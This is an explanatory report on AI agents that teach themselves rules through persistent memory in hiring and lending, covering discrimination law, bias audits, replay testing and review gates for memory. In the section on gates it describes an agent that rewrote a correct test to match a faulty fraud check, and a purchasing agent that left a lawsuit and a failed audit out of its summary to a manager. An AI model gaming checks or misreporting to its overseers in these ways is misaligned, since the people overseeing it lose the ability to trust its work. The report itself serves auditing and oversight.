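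The EEOC was never very active against hiring AI, however. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says that even before the 2025 order, the agency hadn't brought a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI. In its best-known case about screening software, the EEOC said that a coded rule at iTutorGroup rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Such a rule openly uses age, so the agency could still pursue it as intentional discrimination. The 2025 change matters more for rules that look neutral, such as the one about time out of work.

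An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue over discriminatory effects. They must first file a complaint with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. In Lewis v. City of Chicago (2010), the Supreme Court held that each use of a discriminatory practice can give rise to a new claim. The deadline would run from when the agent used the note against an applicant, not from when it wrote the note. But the applicant may not know that the note exists, or even that the insurer uses AI. Claims Journal reports that experts think this is one reason there have been so few lawsuits.

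Lending law has changed more than employment law. Regulation B lost its effects test in July 2026, though lenders still can't treat people differently because of race or sex, or deliberately use a neutral fact as a substitute for either. The noodle bar's owner would have trouble using Regulation B to challenge the restaurant note, even if the note mostly excluded immigrants. Home buyers have another option, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers discriminatory effects.

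States can act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that its automated underwriting harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

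### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits of some hiring software. It covers tools that use AI or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the law by treating an agent's recommendation as one of several equally weighted factors.

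Before using a covered tool, the employer must have an independent auditor test it. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, usually from the tool's past results. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often people in each group score above the median. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

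The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though publishing it would give potential plaintiffs useful evidence. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't directly test for the kinds of harm at issue in Mobley's claims on those two grounds.

For an agent with memory, the larger problem is that an audit remains valid for a year. The insurer's agent could pass in January with a ratio of 0.95 and write its note on 1 March. Nothing in the law requires a new audit when the memory changes. If a recruiter finds and deletes the note at the end of May, the next audit might combine all 12 months:

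| Period | Men recommended | Women recommended | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months without the note | 1,800 of 4,500 | 1,710 of 4,500 | 0.95 |
| Three months with the note | 540 of 1,500 | 399 of 1,500 | 0.74 |
| Whole year | 2,340 of 6,000 | 2,109 of 6,000 | 0.90 |

The next published result, 0.90, would look acceptable, even though the note had kept the agent from recommending 171 women and 60 men. Monthly ratios would show the drop, but the city's rules don't require them. Both audits could be accurate and still miss the period when the agent's screening was least fair.

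Enforcement has been weak even for ordinary tools. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. The state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may have had no covered tools, or decided that theirs didn't qualify, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

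### Do employers have to keep the memory?

Requirements vary by state, and California's are the clearest. Its rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover software that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they still apply when a recruiter makes the final decision. Employers must keep selection criteria and automated-decision system data for four years. This data includes anything the system uses or produces, and any data used to customise it for a particular employer.

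The insurer's note seems to qualify because the agent used it to assess applicants, it customised the agent for the insurer, and it worked as a selection criterion. A California employer that overwrites such notes, or lets a vendor delete old versions, is taking a serious risk. The rules are less clear about entries that the agent never retrieved, but identifying them would require a complete retrieval log.

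California doesn't require bias audits, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. A January test would therefore be weaker evidence about an April decision if the agent had added 200 entries to its memory in between.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in hiring in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or use zip codes as a substitute for such a group. They must also give notice that they use AI. The law applies to the note's effects no matter how the agent came to write it, but has no separate rule on keeping AI records. An employer that deleted the note would still be responsible for its effects, but might be unable to show what it contained.

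From 1 January 2027, Colorado's amended act covers both hiring and lending. It drops the yearly impact assessments required by the 2024 version and relies more on notices, explanations, correction of personal data and human review. Employers must keep their compliance records for three years. To show that it explained a rejection accurately, an employer would probably need the agent's memory entry, though the act is less clear about this than California's rules are.

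| Law | Must the employer keep a memory entry that affected hiring? |
|---|---|
| Federal record rules | Probably, for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | It has no rule on keeping a tool's memory |
| California's 2025 rules | Yes, very likely, for four years |
| Illinois's 2026 law | It has no record rule specific to AI |
| Colorado's amended act | Probably, for three years, if the entry is needed to show compliance |

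A national employer would find it simplest to follow California's four-year rule everywhere. Storing the agent's memory would cost little because it is only text. But the memory may contain details about past applicants, which the employer would have to protect for those four years.

### How much do recruiters control?

Software can influence a hiring decision even when a person has the final say, a safeguard that vendors and employers often stress. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. The software often defined the job's requirements, wrote the interview questions and scoring guides, and summarised what candidates had said, though the recruiters believed they had the final say. By the time a recruiter chose between two candidates, the software had already influenced what she knew about them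 and how she judged them.

Many participants also felt pressured to use these tools, by their managers or by applicants' own use of AI. They reported only small gains in efficiency, and Surati and colleagues worry that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing the skills they need to check the software. The sample is small and leaves out recruiters who don't use AI, and many participants used chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than agents with memory. A shared memory could give recruiters even less control, because a recruiter sees the scoring guide she asks ChatGPT to write but may never see a note the agent wrote based on a colleague's rejections.

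There is little direct evidence on recruiting agents. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviews 40 representative works on AI recruitment. None tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together, and none established that a system could safely make final hiring decisions on its own. Zhao and Wei selected the works to show how the field has developed, so these gaps may not apply to every study. Still, the gaps suggest that an employer can't rely on published tests to show that its agent is fair, particularly after the agent has learned from the employer's recruiters.

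### The employers' case

Employers can reasonably object that auditing an agent after every change would be very expensive. Suppose an independent audit costs $15,000, an invented figure. The insurer screens 12,000 people a year, so auditing once a year would cost $1.25 per applicant and auditing monthly would cost $15. A firm that hires ten people a year would pay far more per applicant and have too few results to learn much from.

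But if the insurer already collects applicants' sex and race for its yearly audit, it can calculate impact ratios each month in a spreadsheet and pay an independent auditor only when something looks wrong. Monthly checks would have revealed the note's effect within a month. They would work less well for age or disability, which many employers don't record for applicants. Workday says the data both sides have exchanged in Mobley's case doesn't include applicants' ages.

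Some employers also fear that acting on the results could expose them to a different claim. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done better. The Court still allowed employers to consider fairness when designing a test. Deleting a baseless note before the next applicants arrive looks more like redesigning a test than discarding its results, especially if the employer would delete it whichever group it harmed. Changing decisions the agent has already made would be riskier.

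The strongest objection is that people discriminate too, and nobody audits them every year. In a 2022 study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. Applications with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply than similar ones with distinctively white names. About a quarter of all applications got a reply, so the impact ratio was about 0.9. On average, these employers would have passed the four-fifths test, so passing it doesn't show that a human process is fair.

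*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared people and software more directly, using 58,765 recruiting jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters working without AI produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more people themselves. However, recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the jobs in each group may have differed. The system also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which probably made the recruiters' lists fairer. It recommended candidates but wasn't an agent that wrote its own rules.

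This evidence supports keeping people involved, provided they do some searching of their own. At the insurer, a recruiter who reads only the agent's recommended list will never see the women the agent removed because of the note. If she also searched the full pool each week, she would probably find some good candidates with long gaps in their work history and could ask why the agent had left them out.

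## How can a reviewer find the rules an agent has taught itself?

A recruiter who searches the whole applicant pool may notice that people with career gaps are missing, but only if she happens to look for them. A reviewer can search more systematically in six steps:

1. List every store that the agent reads.
2. Save a memory snapshot, a copy of the whole memory at one moment.
3. Compare it with the previous snapshot.
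4. Pick out entries that link a condition to an outcome.
5. Check those entries against the firm's written policy.
6. Replay past cases with and without the memory.

The first five steps take little work, and a reviewer can use them to find the obvious rules. The replay takes more work, but with it the reviewer can find rules that nobody would recognise by reading the entries.

### From a list of stores to a list of suspects

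An agent often draws on more than its notes and past cases. Ding and colleagues say stored state also includes task ledgers, permissions, shared workspaces and the triggers that start an agent's work. For example, a ledger that still marks a branch as "closed to new lending" could lead an agent to decline everyone who applies there. To check that the list of stores is complete, the reviewer can save the full text the model receives for about twenty cases and trace each passage to its source. A passage with no known source points to a store missing from the list.

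People can't read some memory stores. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its memory in a matrix of numbers. It also cites research in which reusing a model's saved internal state led to different decisions from processing the same text afresh. A reviewer can test such stores only by replay.

A snapshot should record when the agent wrote each entry and in which session. It should also include the search index, because if the index changes, the agent can retrieve the same entries for different cases. The agent must stop writing while the software makes the copy, or the snapshot may combine two states of the memory.

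Suppose a lender's agent had 400 memory entries at the end of June. In July it added 75, deleted 15 and edited 30, leaving 460. A reviewer can read the 120 changes instead of all 460 entries. Deletions matter because removing an exception can make a rule stricter. Small edits matter because they can make a claim sound more certain. Lin and colleagues report a study in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. For example, "dental practices might be slow to pay" could become "dental practices pay slowly", which sounds much more like a reason to refuse a loan.

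Next, the reviewer restates each change as a condition and an outcome, if it has them, and looks up what the written policy requires. A language model can do the first pass if a person checks a sample of the entries it sets aside.

| New entry | Condition and outcome | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Taxi drivers: bank statements unreliable, get two years of accounts" | If the applicant drives a taxi, require two years of accounts | Six months of bank statements are enough for anyone |
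| "Fine at 1.15 with a guarantor" | If there is a guarantor, accept income of 1.15 times debt payments | The minimum is 1.25, with no exceptions |
| "Florists: sales drop after February, suggest a smaller loan" | If the applicant is a florist, recommend a smaller loan | Nothing about florists |

The first two entries contradict the policy, so a careful reader will catch them. The third is easier to miss because the policy doesn't mention florists, just as the bank's policy didn't mention young restaurants.

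### Rules that nobody wrote down

Some rules come from several entries that look harmless on their own. A hiring agent might have stored "people with recent experience finish training sooner", "slow trainees cost the team its bonus" and "if two candidates are close, prefer the one who will be quicker to train". Together, they disadvantage anyone returning from a career break. Lin and colleagues warn that a cluster of slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behaviour long before any single entry triggers a safety filter.

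Other entries matter only when the agent retrieves them together. One entry might be "Ms Ortega must check foreign degrees", and another "Ms Ortega's checks take two weeks; do not hold a vacancy open longer than one". An agent that retrieves both could reject every applicant with a foreign degree. Neither entry contains the word "reject", and each is a reasonable note about office routine.

The choice of examples can also imply a rule. Suppose a travel company uses an agent to recommend applicants for interview. Last year its recruiters considered 130 people with a career gap of more than a year and interviewed 80 of them. To save space, the memory software keeps only cases with long comments from recruiters, who rarely explain why they chose to interview someone. Ten of the 130 cases remain, and nine are rejections. If the software had kept ten at random, the chance of at least nine rejections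 would have been less than one in 1,000.

All ten of those records are accurate, so checking them individually would reveal nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which an agent's behaviour changed with which experiences it kept, or the order in which it consolidated them, even though each experience was valid. The reviewer can look for this problem by comparing the outcomes of the stored cases with those of all similar cases.

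### Four ways to replay a case

In a replay test, the reviewer runs past cases through the agent again, changing one thing and keeping everything else the same, and compares the decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists what to specify, including the model, the prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the parser (the code that extracts a decision from the model's answer). It also distinguishes calling tools again from supplying their saved responses. A credit report ordered today might show a payment missed last week, so a lender should normally replay the report that the agent originally received. If the agent requests something it didn't request the first time, there is no saved response to supply. The reviewer needs to decide in advance how to handle such cases, for instance by setting them aside and reporting how many there were.

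The agent must not save anything to memory during the test, or early cases could influence later ones. The software should also hide each applicant's own stored record, because the agent might otherwise find its old decision and repeat it.

The simplest test is to compare the agent's decisions with and without all its memory, which shows whether memory changes decisions and for whom. *ConMem* (2026) makes this comparison with identical model settings. A separate check then determines whether the memory materially changed the answer, so that ordinary variation isn't counted as an effect of memory. Removing the memory also shortens the input, which could itself affect the decision, so the reviewer can repeat the test with neutral text of the same length in place of the memory.

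A reviewer can remove one entry and rerun the decision in two ways. If the reviewer keeps the other retrieved entries fixed, the test shows whether the removed entry affected the decision. If the software searches the memory again, it usually retrieves another entry in its place, and the test shows what would happen if staff deleted the original. A bank could find that the restaurant note had caused a refusal, but that deleting it would not change the decision because the software would retrieve a similar note.

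Rewording an entry shows which part of it matters. The reviewer could change "recommend decline" to "check that the file is complete", or "restaurants" to "florists". Each edit needs a control, such as a change to the entry's date, because any change of wording might affect the output slightly.

In the fourth design, the reviewer keeps the memory and changes one attribute of the applicant, as in the test that changed the noodle bar to a florist. The reviewer has to think of the attribute first, and the altered files can be misleading. For example, filling a two-year gap in a CV means inventing a job, which also gives the applicant more experience.

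### Why one run isn't enough

An agent can give different answers to the same case. In Khatchadourian's tests on 50 invented compliance alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, and Gemini Flash on 68%. A small Qwen model was consistent on every alert across eight runs. Newer models may be more consistent, but a reviewer can't assume so without testing.

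Developers can reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two older models changed their verdicts when judging answers. Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from how the provider's computers process requests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such differences matter most for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Borderline applicants are therefore the most likely to get different answers.

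Taking the majority of several runs reduces this noise. If an agent passes an applicant with probability p on each run, the chance that at least three of five runs pass them is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.9, the majority of five runs passes the applicant 99% of the time. Using majorities of five instead of single runs reduces the chance that two results disagree from 18% to less than 2%. For p = 0.6, the majority passes the applicant only 68% of the time, so five runs are too few to settle a close case.

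Looking only at the majority result of repeated runs can also hide a real effect. If memory lowers someone's chance of passing a single run from 95% to 70%, they will still pass a majority of five runs 84% of the time. But a real applicant normally gets one run, so their risk of rejection has risen from 5% to 30%. The reviewer should therefore record how many runs each person passed as well as the majority result.

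Both versions of a test need the same number of runs, because more runs give the agent's answers more chances to differ. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent with a 90% chance of giving its usual answer will give the same answer in every run 73% of the time over three runs, but only 43% over eight. Consistent answers aren't necessarily right. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact every time.

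### A thousand past applicants

The travel company's reviewer reruns the agent on 1,000 past applicants, leaving out anyone whose case is in the memory. The agent assesses each applicant five times with the memory and five times without it, and the reviewer takes the majority result from each set.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Pass without memory | 420 (70%) | 272 (68%) | 0.97 |
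| Pass with memory | 404 (67.3%) | 208 (52%) | 0.77 |

The memory reverses 80 decisions, all from pass to fail. To measure ordinary variation, the reviewer repeats the whole test without memory, and only 12 people get a different result. Chance differences would also tend to go in both directions. If each reversal were equally likely to help or harm the applicant, there would be almost no chance of all 80 being harmful.

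The reviewer then looks for what these people have in common. Of the 80, 72 have a career gap of more than a year. Without memory, the agent passed 90 people with such gaps, so the learned rule rejects 80% of them. With memory, the agent reverses only eight of the other 602 passes, few enough to be ordinary variation.

Suppose 75 of those 90 people are women. With memory, the agent rejects 60 of the 75 women and 12 of the 15 men, which is 80% of each group. The rule still harms women more as a group because more of them have career gaps. Among those who passed without memory, 28% of the women had a gap, compared with 4% of the men.

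The test shows that the memory caused nearly all of these reversals, at least for this model, snapshot and set of applicants. But the agent may be responding to something other than the gap itself, such as older qualifications or more part-time work, so the reviewer should try the same CVs with and without a gap. The reviewer should also confirm the pattern on applicants who weren't in the first test, because it was found by searching through many characteristics.

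The test does not prove that the company turned away 72 people because of the rule. The memory may have been different when they applied, and recruiters could have overruled the agent. Men and women pass at similar rates without memory (a ratio of 0.97), but the agent may still choose the wrong people. The rule's lawfulness depends partly on whether the job requires recent experience, which a replay cannot determine.

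### Which entries are responsible?

The reviewer searches the travel company's memory for "career gap" and finds no rule, because the agent is following the nine stored rejections. Removing any one of them restores hardly anyone, because the other eight remain. Removing all nine restores 66 of the 72 people.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove that removing one entry at a time misses duplicates like these. They also tested this on 745 questions about long conversations, with faulty entries planted in the memory. Removing entries individually led to the right answer 87.2% of the time when a single entry caused the error, but only 6.3% of the time when two entries duplicated each other.

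Their own method first measures the agent's performance with no entries, then adds the entries one by one in a random order and records how each changes the result. It repeats this in many orders and averages each entry's effect, which gives the entry's Shapley value. If two duplicate notes together raise the chance of a refusal by 60 percentage points, each gets 30. The method led to the right answer for 68.4% of duplicated errors and 91.8% of errors that depended on two entries acting together. For errors caused by a single faulty entry, the rate was 89.6%, only a small advantage over the simpler test, so a reviewer can reasonably start with that test.

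If the travel company's memory has 300 entries, removing each in turn for 1,000 applicants, with five runs each, would take 1.5 million runs. The reviewer can instead test only the 72 affected people and the 40 or so entries that the software retrieved for them, which takes 14,400 runs. Testing groups of entries needs many more runs. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of agents that manage investment portfolios, reduces the number with a fractional factorial experiment. Four factors, each switched on or off, give 16 combinations, but a well-chosen eight are enough to estimate each factor's effect. The estimates can be wrong, though, if three factors interact strongly.

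Records of which entries the agent retrieved cannot replace these experiments if the software always retrieves the same number of entries, as is common. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that no amount of these records can then establish how much any single entry contributes to the agent's success. For example, suppose the software always retrieves two entries and the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The records are equally consistent with each entry adding 10 points to a success rate that would otherwise be 40% and with each subtracting 10 points from one that would otherwise be 80%.

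Behnam's remedy is to vary how many entries the agent retrieves and to include relevant ones that it has rarely used. On one benchmark, this made it possible to determine the value of 79.7% of entries from the records, up from 0.1%, but accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A lender might accept that loss of accuracy in a replay but not in decisions about real applicants.

Simple shortcuts for finding suspect entries also work less well than testing. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks entries by their estimated effect and by how oddly they fit with the rest of the memory. In one set of tests with GPT-4o, deleting its top suspects cut the success rate of planted harmful entries from 70% to zero, while deleting the most frequently retrieved entries removed only part of the problem. A rule the agent learned by accident may fit in with the rest of the memory much better than a planted entry, which would lower its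 ranking.

### Counterfactual memory regret

Counting reversals shows how often memory changes a decision, but not how much harm the changes do. Lin and colleagues mention a measure called counterfactual memory regret, which comes from Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*. Their paper is about deliberate attacks on memory, but the measure works equally well for an agent's own mistakes. It is the average difference in loss between two runs of the same task, one with an edited memory and one with the clean original:

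CMR = E[L(edited) − L(clean)]

The loss L is 0 if the agent meets every requirement of the task and 1 if it meets none. For pass-or-fail tasks, a regret of 0.10 means the edited memory causes 10 more failures per 100 tasks. The edit must reach the model only through the memory, or the comparison will include other influences.

To use the measure, the travel company has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose recruiters review the 80 reversed files without knowing what the agent decided, and judge that 70 of the people deserved an interview and 10 didn't. Compared with no memory, the memory caused 70 mistakes and corrected 10, so the regret is 60 in 1,000, or 0.06. The harm is more concentrated than that average suggests. If 64 of the 72 people with career gaps deserved an interview and eight didn't, the regret for the 90 who passed without memory is 56 in 90, or 0.62.

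Zou and colleagues also tested whether the harm came from the specific detail they had changed. Removing that detail lowered the regret by 0.34, while removing a comparable but irrelevant one lowered it by 0.02, which could be chance. Their tasks had predefined checks for success, which a lender lacks for applicants it refused. The lender would need a substitute, such as blind review or compliance with its written policy, and the result would depend on which it chose.

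### What to log for each decision

A replay months later needs the following records for every decision:

- the application and every tool response, as the agent received them;
- the exact text and order of the retrieved entries, and a reference to the memory snapshot;
- the instructions, the model version and the settings that the software actually sent;
- the versions and settings of the search software;
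- the model's full answer, the decision that the software extracted from it, and any errors or retries;
- who approved or changed the decision, when and why.

A reviewer with only the retrieved entries could repeat the original decision, but would need the snapshot to test what the agent would have retrieved if one of those entries had been missing.

Khatchadourian's own records show how a log can fail. When his software couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in "investigate" for compliance alerts, and the log didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. A reviewer would most want to examine the cases where decisions had varied between runs, but the software rewrote the logs of those cases and left the tool responses empty.

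Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, reviewed studies of trading agents to see whether their records would let someone reconstruct a single decision. They looked for five things: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. Ren and colleagues also argue that a record the agent can rewrite is no better than the agent's own account, so the log should be kept where the agent can't edit it.

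The log also needs to be well organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test in which a language model searched the records of 44 runs of a system for developing trading strategies. All 44 decisions could be replayed when the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, but none could be replayed when the same files were unsorted or when only the final ones were available.

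A firm can't rerun a model that its vendor has withdrawn, even with a complete log. A firm that relies on a hosted model should therefore run the comparison with and without memory while the model is still available, and keep the results with the snapshot.

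## How can memory be put under change control while the agent still learns?

A replay finds a learned rule only after the agent has written it, and often after the agent has used it on real people. A firm can also control what enters the memory. Looser controls let the agent learn more but let through more unapproved rules.

### Four levels of control

| Control | What it stops | What it lets through | Main cost |
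|---|---|---|---|
| No memory in lending, hiring or compliance decisions | Rules learned from earlier cases | Bias in the model and mistakes in the developer's instructions | The agent repeats mistakes that staff have already corrected |
| Approved memory that the agent can only read | New rules between reviews | Bad entries that reviewers approved, and entries that are out of date | Useful lessons wait for the next review |
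| A gate that holds new entries until someone reviews them | Rules that the filter and the reviewer recognise | Rules they miss, including patterns in raw cases | Reviewers' time |
| Free writing with expiry and monitoring | Rules that would last a long time or affect many people | Every new rule, until it expires or someone notices it | Harm to applicants in the meantime |

A bank that turns memory off must also start a new session for each applicant. If the agent handles 50 files in one session, the first 49 may still be in its context window when it reads the last, so it can pick up a rule from them without storing anything in memory. The bank can still let the agent remember how each loan officer likes reports laid out, as long as the agent can't retrieve those notes while assessing an applicant.

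With read-only memory, people decide what the agent may remember and then lock it. Lin and colleagues describe one such system, VerificAgent, in which people check candidate memories before they are frozen. The main drawback is delay. If the tax authority changes a form in April and the bank approves new entries once a quarter, the agent could ask applicants for the old form until July. For a small lender whose rules rarely change, avoiding daily reviews may be worth the delay.

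At the loosest level, software cleans up after the agent. In *MemArchitect*, Suresh Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026) borrow a formula from flashcard programs to estimate how much an entry has faded:

R(t) = 1 / (1 + (19/9) · t/S)

Here t is the time since the agent last used the entry, and S is the entry's stability, which grows with successful use. During a clean-up, the software deletes entries with R below 0.3 and condenses those between 0.3 and 0.7 into general facts. An unused entry with a stability of 30 days would reach the deletion threshold after about 33 days. Each entry also has a trust score, which rises when the agent's answers seem to draw on it.

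This is a poor way to control learned rules. The restaurant note would come up for about 19 applicants a month, so it would stay fresh and gain trust. A rarely needed exception to it might disappear. A lender should therefore count an entry's expiry from the day the agent wrote it or someone last approved it, no matter how often the agent uses it.

Suresh Kumar and colleagues tested their system, MemArchitect, on questions about long conversations and report average accuracy of 69.5%, against 62.0% for two other memory systems. With a small Qwen model, MemArchitect beat its rival on all four types of question, but with Llama 3.1 8B it averaged only 44%, against 57% for a rival that kept everything. On questions about times and dates it scored 27.1% against 72.0%, because it had deleted details that came up only once. The parts that would filter new entries and settle contradictions were only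 planned, so these results are evidence about expiry but not about a gate.

### The parts of a gate

A gate puts each proposed entry in a separate store, where the agent can't retrieve it, and then sorts the entries by type. "Ms Lee's employer confirmed her salary on 4 May" is a fact about one applicant, "list debts before income" is a loan officer's preference, and the restaurant note is a rule. The gate can save most facts and preferences immediately and hold the rules for review.

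Sorting entries by their wording is unreliable, because a model can apply a harmless note far outside the work that produced it. In one example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note after a user asked for blunt criticism of some arguments. With that note in memory, the agent later marked down a mathematical proof that human graders had given full marks. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 learned from ten routine repairs that when a program and its test disagree, the test is out of date. It then worked on a faulty fraud check that flagged a transaction only if every warning sign was present. With each of six notes recording that lesson, the agent rewrote the correct test to match the faulty check. Without memory, it left the test's expected values unchanged in all 12 sessions.

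The gate can reduce the damage from bad sorting by limiting where each type of entry can be used. If the software ties every fact to an applicant's file number, a rule about restaurants that it mistakes for a fact can't affect other applicants. Preferences are harder to contain, since one officer's preference may affect everyone whose file that officer handles. The software should at least withhold preferences while the agent is deciding what to recommend.

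Each entry also needs a record of where it came from. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, compares memory to a software supply chain, in which components have producers, versions and dependencies. It recommends recording who wrote an entry and when, and setting its risk level by how the agent may use it. A bank should record the source and the author separately. The agent wrote the restaurant note based on an underwriter's feedback, so a record that named only the underwriter would wrongly suggest that she proposed the rule.

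The person who approves a rule shouldn't belong to the team that runs the agent. That team may be judged on how many files it processes, which would give it a reason to approve rules without proper review. The head of credit risk, or a delegate, should approve lending rules, and the head of anti-money-laundering compliance should approve rules for closing alerts.

Approvers also need more than the agent's summary. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a purchasing agent that gives a manager three points in favour of a supplier and omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves, and the log records the approval step as having worked. To avoid this, the gate should take its evidence directly from the bank's files. For the restaurant note, it would show the three underwriter comments about paperwork,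 the 21 or so young restaurants whose files went through that month, and a short replay of the decisions the note would change. An approver who saw this evidence would probably reject the note within a minute.

Some approved lessons should then be moved out of memory and into software. Suppose the bank agrees that seasonal workers must supply two years of tax returns. A developer can add that requirement to the application software under ordinary change control, so every seasonal worker gets the same request whether or not the agent retrieves the memory entry. The developer should also delete the entry. Otherwise, if the bank later reduces the requirement to one year, the agent might keep asking for two.

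Lessons that call for judgement are harder to turn into code. "Check whether the landlord's letter fits the rent shown in the bank statements" is useful advice, but a program would need many rules to cover it. The bank can keep such advice as an approved entry that the agent can read but not change.

### Refusing to learn from copied evidence

In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) propose a filter called GovMem, which checks whether the evidence for a lesson is independent. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so ten recommendations based on the same restaurant note would count as roughly one. It then looks for evidence against the lesson and checks how widely the lesson applies. Finally, it saves the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

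Qi and colleagues tested several filters on 120 candidate lessons from their own project. People had labelled 67 of the lessons safe to save automatically.

| Filter | Saved automatically | Unsafe share of those saved | Safe lessons saved | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks source and scope only | 105 | 37% | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 10% | 97% | 38% |
| Sends all lessons with non-independent evidence to a person | 61 | 3% | 88% | 49% |
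| GovMem | 31 | 3% | 45% | 69% |

GovMem saved only one unsafe lesson, but it left people to do most of the reviewing. A cruder rule, reviewing every lesson whose evidence isn't independent, was about as safe and needed much less review. A bank could reasonably start with that rule, provided its records show which observations share a source. But the sample is small. On the 35 lessons held back for a final test, GovMem's unsafe share was 11%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 38%.

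In a harder test, Qi and colleagues selected 133 suspicious or important candidate lessons from other teams' programming agents. These included 72 that a dependency-based filter had marked for saving and 11 that had passed a further verification check. Human reviewers found none of the 133 safe to save automatically. The supposed verification was often routine test output or the agent's own account of its debugging. Qi and colleagues therefore present GovMem as a way to diagnose bad lessons, not as a proven way to save lessons automatically. They haven't yet tested whether wrongly saved lessons harm later decisions.

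Independent evidence can still support a bad rule. The three returned restaurant files were separate cases, so grouping them by source might not have stopped the note. Looking for evidence against the note in the files that went through would have been more useful.

### Thirty hours of review a day

The staff time a gate requires depends mainly on how many entries people must review. Suppose a large lender's agents handle 2,000 cases a day and write 0.3 entries per case, or 600 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 30 hours a day, or full-time work for at least four people. If a filter sends only 30 of them to a reviewer, that person can spend ten minutes on each and finish in five hours.

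Suppose 30 of the day's 600 entries really are rules, and the filter catches 27. The three it misses each day add up to 750 unreviewed rules in the memory over a year of 250 working days.

Even this assumes a very good filter, one that flags almost nothing but rules when only 5% of the entries are rules. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the 570 harmless entries, the reviewer would get about 28 more and the work would take more than nine hours. The filters that Qi and colleagues tested would send on far more. At GovMem's rate, 415 of the 600 entries would go to a person, which would take about 21 hours even at three minutes each. The cruder filter would send 295, which would take about 15 hours. A lender's entries may be easier to sort than lessons from a research project, but the lender should measure this before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

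The lender could reduce the review load by approving some narrow types of lesson in advance, as the FDA does for changes to medical devices. It could also have the agent save less to memory, since many of the 600 entries probably repeat what is already in the loan file.

Some rules will get past any filter, so the gate needs expiry dates and replay tests as backup. If unreviewed entries expire after 20 working days, no more than 60 missed rules are active at once. A monthly replay can then help identify the ones that change many decisions. The agent may relearn an expired rule from the same old cases, so the raw cases need expiry dates too, and the gate should compare each new proposal with a list of rules that reviewers have rejected.

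### Withdrawing a rule and its effects

When a bad rule does get through, the bank has to remove it and deal with what it caused. Lin and colleagues, in a survey first published in April 2026 and expanded in November, set out five capabilities that a controlled memory should have:

| Capability | What it requires | In the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every entry has an authenticated source and passes a permission check before storage | The bank decides whether an agent may store lending rules at all |
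| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace an entry back through every summary and merge | Staff can get from the note to the three original files |
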